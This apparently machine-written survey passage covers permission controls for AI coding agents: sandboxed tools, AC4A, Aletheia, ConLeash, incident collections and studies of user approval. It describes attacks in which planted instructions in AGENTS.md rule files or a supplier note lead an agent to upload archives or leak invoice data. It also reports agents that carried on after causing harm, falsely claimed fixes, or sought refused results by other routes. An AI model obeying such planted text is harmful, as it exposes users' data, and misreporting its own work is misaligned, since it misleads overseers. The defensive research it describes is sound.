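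The study also explains that only permission checks in Android's system process are effective. Parts of Android's library, which runs inside the app's own process, check permissions too, but an app can bypass them by contacting the system process directly. Anyone who puts a sandbox inside the code it is meant to restrict therefore has to show that the code can't bypass it.

### Sandboxes inside the tool's code

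Adam and colleagues put sandboxes inside the code and use static analysis to show that the code can't bypass them. Their system is for tools that a server offers to agents. They trust the user and the policy, but not the model or the tool server. The system is meant to protect against a careless or confused developer and a manipulated model, but it doesn't protect against someone who tampers with the server's operating system or patches the compiled program.

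One example is a `write_file` tool that also sends usage figures to a metrics service. The user's policy permits writes in `~/workspace` for editing tasks and forbids network transmissions when the session contains sensitive data. The tool's synopsis covers both the file write and the transmission but can't specify the path, so the client has to refuse the tool.

The developer can fix this by replacing the ordinary write with a function from a trusted sandbox library. Besides the path and the content, this function takes a configuration that lists what the current call may access. If the path is outside the permitted folder, the write fails.

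A developer might forget to wrap one write, or pass the sandbox a different configuration. A second analysis therefore checks the tool's code for file and network operations outside a sandbox, and for instructions that could change the configuration before it reaches the sandbox. The client refuses the tool if the analysis finds either, though the policy can explicitly permit an unwrapped operation.

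When the client connects, the server sends the synopsis along with an *attestation*, in which security hardware certifies that the server is running the program that the analyser read. The design includes attestation, but the paper's prototype consists of the analyser, the sandbox library and a modified client.

The client compares the access summary with the policy before each call. If the policy allows the call, the client sends it with a sandbox configuration. One sandbox around the whole server wouldn't be enough, because the server may handle calls from several users with different policies at the same time.

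A tool that only drafts a plan has no outside effects, so the client can allow it under any policy. The client refuses a tool with an unprotected forbidden effect, even though the reported effect may be a false alarm. A tool with properly wrapped writes runs under enforcement.

### Four mechanisms, three scenarios

Adam and colleagues compared their prototype with three alternatives in three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful variant:

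- In the *`.env` file* scenario, a developer asks the agent to test a connection, save an API key in the project's `.env` file and add instructions to `.bashrc`. In the harmful variant, the model guesses the wrong folder for the key.
- In the *sensitive code* scenario, a developer uses one tool server for an open-source library and a proprietary application. In the harmful variant, the server secretly sends usage figures over the network.
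- In the *`git push`* scenario, the agent copies a `.env` file into a project and later publishes the project on GitHub. In the harmless variant, the file contains only a debugging setting. In the harmful one, it contains an API key.

The table shows what each mechanism did, with ✗ marking a wrong decision.

| Mechanism | Variant | `.env` file | Sensitive code | `git push` | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
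| No protection | Harmless | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | 3 of 6 |
| | Harmful | Allowed ✗ | Allowed ✗ | Allowed ✗ | |
| One sandbox around the server | Harmless | Blocked ✗ | Allowed | Allowed | 3 of 6 |
| | Harmful | Blocked | Allowed ✗ | Allowed ✗ | |
| Static analysis only | Harmless | Blocked ✗ | Allowed | Allowed | 5 of 6 |
| | Harmful | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | |
| Analysis with small sandboxes | Harmless | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | 6 of 6 |
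| | Harmful | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | |

Sandboxing the whole server led to as many mistakes as using no protection. The sandbox's fixed policy prohibited writes to `.bashrc`, which are usually suspicious but were part of this task. The sandbox also couldn't detect whether the data leaving the machine was sensitive.

Static analysis alone made only one type of error, refusing the legitimate file writes, as described earlier. It correctly blocked the harmful push, but less selectively than the table suggests, because it prohibited all shell commands once the session contained the key. The combined system can instead hide the `.env` file from Git and allow the rest of the project to be pushed.

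In the `git push` scenario, the key leaks through a flow between two actions that are each fine alone, copying the file and publishing a project. The prototype handles this with an access rule that changes during the session, so that once the key is present, the next call loses access to either the file or the network. This works only if something recognises the key. The researchers told the agent what the file contained, and the prototype took its policies from an assumed "oracle" that always supplies the right policy.

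The researchers tested only a few scenarios. They recorded the sessions once, with two of Anthropic's Haiku models, and replayed the recordings for each mechanism. This makes the comparison fair, but a model in a replayed session can't react to a refusal by trying another route. The prototype works only for tools written in Rust, and developers have to modify their code.

An agent could in principle use the same method for its own scripts by calling the sandbox functions, since the second analysis doesn't depend on the author being careful. But agents mostly write Python and shell commands, not Rust.

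### AC4A: working out what is missing

Refusing a call is more useful if the harness can report which permission was missing. AC4A, the access-control system by Sharma and Grossman, computes the missing permission. A permission in AC4A combines an action, such as "read", with a resource in a tree. In a calendar, for example, permission for June 2026 covers every day of that month.

When an agent calls an application, the application's *permission function* works out from the call's actual arguments what the call needs. AC4A then subtracts the granted permissions one at a time, using a function that each application supplies:

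resource_difference(Need, Have) → Remaining

Suppose a call needs to read events from June and July 2026, and the user has granted read access only to June. AC4A subtracts the granted access from the needed access, which leaves July, so it denies the call and shows the user that July is missing. If the user then grants read access to July, the call goes ahead. AC4A checks each action separately, so permission to create events in July doesn't allow the call to read them.

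The same subtraction would work for a static summary. For the four-line script with the name check, subtracting the original grant would leave a remainder that begins with "execute `git`", so the user or the agent would know what to change.

Sharma and Grossman call the difference function sound if it never returns anything beyond the original need. This condition seems too weak. A function that always returns the empty set satisfies it and would approve every request. The containment check needs a different condition:

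Need ⊆ Have ∪ Remaining

The subtraction must leave every required tag that the user hasn't granted. A function must not omit any of these, but it may return extra tags, which causes an unnecessary refusal. In one example, a call needs three tags and the user has granted one. The function can return exactly the other two or, more cautiously, all three. Both results satisfy the stricter condition.

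The paper demonstrates AC4A on a game of noughts and crosses and on booking a flight with Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. An agent with permission to read June's calendar couldn't read July's or add an event on 29 June. It could search for flights once the user allowed it, but it needed one more permission to book flight DL 1847 and another to read the credit card. The same permissions also restricted an agent that used a web browser, because AC4A covered the forbidden parts of each page before the agent saw them. The demonstrations show that the mechanism works as described, but the paper doesn't measure AC4A's error rate.

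AC4A checks each call separately and doesn't analyse the code behind it. If a calendar's permission function lists only January as needed for a call, but the call also reads half of February, AC4A will permit it. On web pages, elements stay visible unless a rule mentions them, so forgetting a rule can expose an element that should be hidden. As a precaution, Sharma and Grossman suggest requiring broad permissions for calls that the permission function doesn't recognise.

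It also matters who or what grants the permissions. In one of AC4A's modes, a language model infers the missing permissions from a denied call and grants them automatically. The developers describe this mode as not secure, apart from the log it leaves. Because the permissions expand to cover whatever the agent attempts, passing the check is no evidence that the access was appropriate.

### Aletheia: testing whether a permission is needed

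Even when a person chooses the grant, it may be too large, and a containment check will then pass code that it shouldn't. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a task can succeed with one permission fewer. It applies the test to rule files such as `AGENTS.md`, which contain instructions for coding agents working in a project. An attacker can edit such a file to include instructions unrelated to the user's task.

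In one example, the user asks the agent to rename the function `calculateTotal`, and the rule file tells the agent to upload `artifact.tar` to another machine first. A language model translates this instruction into permissions to read the archive, run the transfer program and connect to the other machine. Aletheia gives the agent the task once with all three permissions and then three more times, each time without one of them. Every run starts from the same project, and the agent always sees the unchanged rule file.

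After each run, functional tests check the renamed function. Aletheia reports a permission as unnecessary if the results with and without it both pass the tests and removing it reduced what the agent could access. The last condition matters because permissions can overlap. Removing permission to read one file changes nothing if the agent can still read the whole folder.

SkillScope also tests whether an action is necessary, but it removes or neutralises the action itself. Aletheia leaves the instruction in place and withdraws the permission. If the run still succeeds, the sandbox guarantees that it didn't use the withdrawn access.

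Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious rule files in the evaluation and three of the 85 benign ones (3.5%). At these rates, if one rule file in a hundred were malicious, Aletheia would flag about 350 benign files for every 100 malicious ones. Testing a benign file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average. Shi and colleagues don't report the time or cost for malicious files, which would need more runs if they requested more permissions.

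All the tests used GPT-5.5 and the same small task, renaming a function. The task requires very little access, so an unrelated upload is easy to detect. But a legitimate permission to publish a package would also look unnecessary for this task. A team using the method would need tasks and functional tests that cover what its rule files are for.

A failed run doesn't prove that the missing permission was needed, because the agent may have failed for another reason. The user also can't remove every permission that Aletheia reports as unnecessary. If a rule file requests two editing tools and either is enough for the task, each will appear unnecessary, but the agent can't do the work if both are removed.

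## What people can judge from a summary or a command

When a harness can't decide by itself whether to grant a permission, it usually asks the user. Many harnesses also ask without analysing anything first. The information in the prompt limits how well the user can judge the request.

Suppose the file `report.py` contains the first three lines of the script that saves a report, without the check on the name, and an agent wants to run it. The prompt could show the user any of four things:

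| The prompt shows | What a careful user can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The command, `python3 report.py` | Python will run a file with this name | Every access except opening the script |
| The program text | The output path depends on `config.json` | The name in that file, unless the user looks it up |
| A sound access summary | The script may overwrite any `.txt` file that the account can write | Which file it will overwrite this time |
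| The recorded effects of a run whose changes are on hold | The script wrote `build/weekly.txt` | What the next run will do |

A sensible user might refuse the script after reading the summary but accept it after reading the record. The record is easier to compare with the original request, but only the summary is available before the script runs, and it may leave out something the script accesses.

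A longer prompt isn't necessarily more informative. In the `sed -i` example, Codex's prompt contained a check that the file existed, an error message, the edit and a search of the result, but the only effect was to change one word.

### What 290 complaints have in common

Zhong and colleagues collected their 290 reports of agents misusing files from February 2024 to March 2026. They found 205 in GitHub issues, 31 on social media, 25 in product forums, 18 in blog posts and 11 in the US National Vulnerability Database. They left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its output.

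They classed 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits with a demonstrated attack, and 83 as weaknesses without demonstrated harm. The figures on consequences cover the 207 incidents and exploits, excluding reports that lacked the relevant detail. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project to system files, the user's other files or secrets. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in another 11% it made false claims, such as having fixed bugs that were still there. About 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent.

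All 290 reports count towards the causes, and one report can have several. The model contributed to 168, the harness to 218 and the user's review to 105. Three of the narrower causes concern approval:

- In 52 reports, a filter judged the text of a command and not its effect.
- In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompts.
- In 31, the prompt didn't contain enough information for a real decision.

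A filter checks each command against a list of patterns, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user. VS Code Copilot comes with 122 such rules in about 5,600 lines of code, but even that many can't cover every way to delete a file.

Zhong and colleagues connect the other two causes through *approval fatigue*, in which people who face many requests pay less attention to each one and start to approve out of habit. If the prompts are also hard to understand, reading them helps little, so users have even less reason to keep them switched on.

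That explanation is plausible, but a collection of complaints can't show how often anything happens, because nobody knows how many sessions ran without trouble during those two years. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Cursor in 37, but this may only reflect how many people use each product and where they complain. The 80 reports involving automatic approval also don't show that it is more dangerous than prompting, because that would require knowing how many sessions used each.

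The collection also over-represents harm that people notice, because someone whose key leaked silently doesn't know to post about it. The user noticed immediately in 83% of the cases where the user's awareness was known. The cases in which the user never noticed came from security researchers. Secret leaks make up 17% of the incidents and exploits, but their true share could well be higher.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

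A survey can at least show how many people approve requests without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed users of coding agents in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. They recruited through social media and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a platform for paid study participants. They kept 203 of 583 submissions. They removed 251 for suspiciously short completion times alone, all from the social media channel.

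The survey asked how often respondents approved each of seven types of agent action "without close review". Of the 105 people who said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type this way. The share among the other respondents was 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The 61% includes anyone who quickly approves at least one type of action, such as web access, even if they study every deletion. For individual types, the share of all respondents ranged from 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Quick approval can be reasonable when an action is familiar and carries little risk. Respondents weren't asked which actions they had approved in advance through their settings, and the results rely on self-reported habits. The sample wasn't random, and almost two thirds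 of the respondents lived in the United States.

People who knew about the dangers were no more cautious. Among those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those unaware of any. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. They suggest that some users may watch the agent's output and interrupt it instead of studying each prompt.

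People who inspected diffs, the line-by-line lists of changes to code, were less likely to approve reads of secrets, destructive commands and two other types of action without scrutiny. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff may give people something concrete to check, but it may also be that careful people tend both to inspect diffs and to question risky actions. The researchers recommend that agents preview which resources an action will access. They leave it to future studies to test whether such previews improve people's decisions and not only their confidence.

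### Choosing how far an approval extends

A user's answer to an approval prompt for one action often applies to many later ones. If a user selects "Always allow" for a file-reading tool while the agent is looking at source code, the agent can later read a password file with the same tool. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a program that lets users choose how broadly an approval applies. It handles tools that an agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services.

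ConLeash reduces each tool call to four properties: where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does. In one of the paper's examples, an agent calls `read_file` on `/etc/shadow`, where Linux stores users' hashed passwords:

| Property | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | `local` | The file is on the user's machine, outside the working directory |
| Destination | `ctxt` | The contents go into the agent's context |
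| Sensitivity | `tainted` | The file holds system credentials |
| Effect | `{read}` | The call changes nothing |

ConLeash allows a new call without asking the user if an earlier permission covers all four values. Suppose the user has allowed the agent to read any non-sensitive local file into its context. The call to read `/etc/shadow` matches that permission on origin, destination and effect but not on sensitivity, so ConLeash asks the user. A permission for the whole tool would have allowed the call.

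The four properties don't identify the file, however. A private SSH key would get the same four values as `/etc/shadow`, so a permission for sensitive local reads would cover both. ConLeash can therefore attach a path to a permission. When an agent wants to read `/project/src/lib/utils.py`, the user can allow that file, everything in its folder, or everything under `/project/src`, and the choice becomes a rule for later calls. Users can also prohibit actions in plain language, such as sending files from `~/.ssh` to outside networks, and no later approval overrides the prohibition.

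A language model assigns the four values, and a conventional program then applies the rules. If the model labels `/etc/shadow` as harmless, the program will apply the wrong permission. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only relative to the model's labels. Labelling is also slow, taking 4.69 seconds per call, compared with 8.2 milliseconds for the rules.

ConLeash made the expected decision at 98.2% of the steps in 984 test sequences. A language model generated the sequences, and the expected decisions came from simulating ConLeash's own procedure. The score therefore mainly shows that the system applies its rules consistently, not that the rules match what users want.

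Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers. ConLeash flagged 278 of the 291 calls that went beyond an earlier permission, while Claude Code's automatic mode flagged six. But ConLeash was built to catch such calls, whereas the automatic mode looks for actions that are dangerous in themselves. The researchers describe the two as complementary.

Sixteen people then tried ConLeash and an ordinary prompt. They granted lasting permissions in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, each limited in scope, compared with 13.3% with the ordinary prompt, each covering a whole tool. ConLeash also allowed 41.9% of calls based on earlier answers. Participants gave it a median rating of 5 out of 5 for informed consent, compared with 4 for the ordinary prompt, and 15 of them preferred it.

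These results show that people will use narrower options when they are offered. Participants felt better informed, but that doesn't mean they would refuse more harmful calls. Before the study, 13 of the 16 said they used "Always allow" just to get rid of prompts. If they do the same with ConLeash, a careless click will still create a rule, but the rule will cover a folder instead of the whole disk.

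*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. It recommends that tools not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may just be tired. It also recommends letting users say whether a refusal applies to one action or to the agent's whole approach. Otherwise, the agent may try to reach the same result by other means.

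### Do better prompts lead to better decisions?

Supporters of showing access summaries at the prompt argue that people can't consent to effects they can't see. Sceptics reply that users already ignore short prompts and are unlikely to read longer ones. An experiment could settle part of this dispute by showing one group shell commands and another group access summaries of the same commands. No controlled study of exactly this kind seems to have been published, but two experiments come close.

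Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests from an agent, half of them harmful. In one scenario, the user wants the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request appears harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the file was created.

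Each participant saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| The prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The description and the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

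The exact arguments come closest to a precise summary of what one call accesses, since they name the file and the recipient. Participants who saw them still approved 43% of the harmful requests. Many of these requests were harmful only because of earlier steps, which a summary of the last step can't show.

Most of the improvement came from adding information, though organising it may also have helped. Hossain and colleagues estimate that stating the consequence lowered harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on several linked steps, each prompt led to seven harmful approvals out of 30.

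The statements in this experiment were specific and true, which limits what it implies for static analysis. A participant read that the attachment contained raw invoice rows. With a sound static analysis, the summary is often only that the attachment might contain any file on the disk. Hossain and colleagues also warn that people may trust a wrong summary just because it sounds confident, and they propose a study with deliberately false summaries. The tasks involved email, documents and purchasing, so the results may not carry over to shell commands.

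*Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026) reports a much smaller comparison, in which ten researchers and developers judged cases from source fragments and from an organised ledger of the same facts. They gave 18 adequate answers out of 20 with the fragments and 20 out of 20 with the ledger. Nobody approved anything unsafe in either format, so the test was too easy to show whether the ledger prevents unsafe approvals.

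### Fewer prompts, more approvals

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people who see fewer prompts decide more carefully, as they should if fatigue were the whole problem. In the study, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Every prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved.

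One group decided on each action individually and allowed 40.3% of the seven excessive actions, although the descriptions were clear. Another group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but this group let more of the excessive actions through, with a blocking rate about 20 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment.

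The participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most of the decisions at the prompt, where they approved 66.8% of the excessive actions. Yan treats this last comparison as exploratory because the rules determined which actions each person saw. Still, it is evidence against the idea that reducing the number of prompts is enough to make people more careful.

Some of these approvals may have been deliberate. In the first group, 30 of 34 participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Nobody had asked for the call, yet many people would welcome it. An access summary can't resolve such cases, because it describes what an action does and the user is deciding whether they want it.

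Neither experiment could produce the fatigue of a real working day, because participants made 12 or at most 18 decisions, whereas a coding session can involve hundreds. At the median times reported by Hossain and colleagues, a hundred short prompts would take about 27 minutes, and a hundred prompts with a stated consequence would take about 55. Few users would spend nearly an hour on prompts, and those who tried would probably read the last ones less carefully than the first.

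Detailed prompts are therefore realistic only if the harness shows few of them. An automated containment check can clear many scripts before anyone sees them, and YoloFS avoided prompts inside the project by letting users undo changes. The remaining requests are more likely to deserve half a minute of attention. For `report.py`, the prompt could then show that the script writes one text file, that `config.json` currently sets the path to `build/weekly.txt`, and that changing the name there could make the script write elsewhere.
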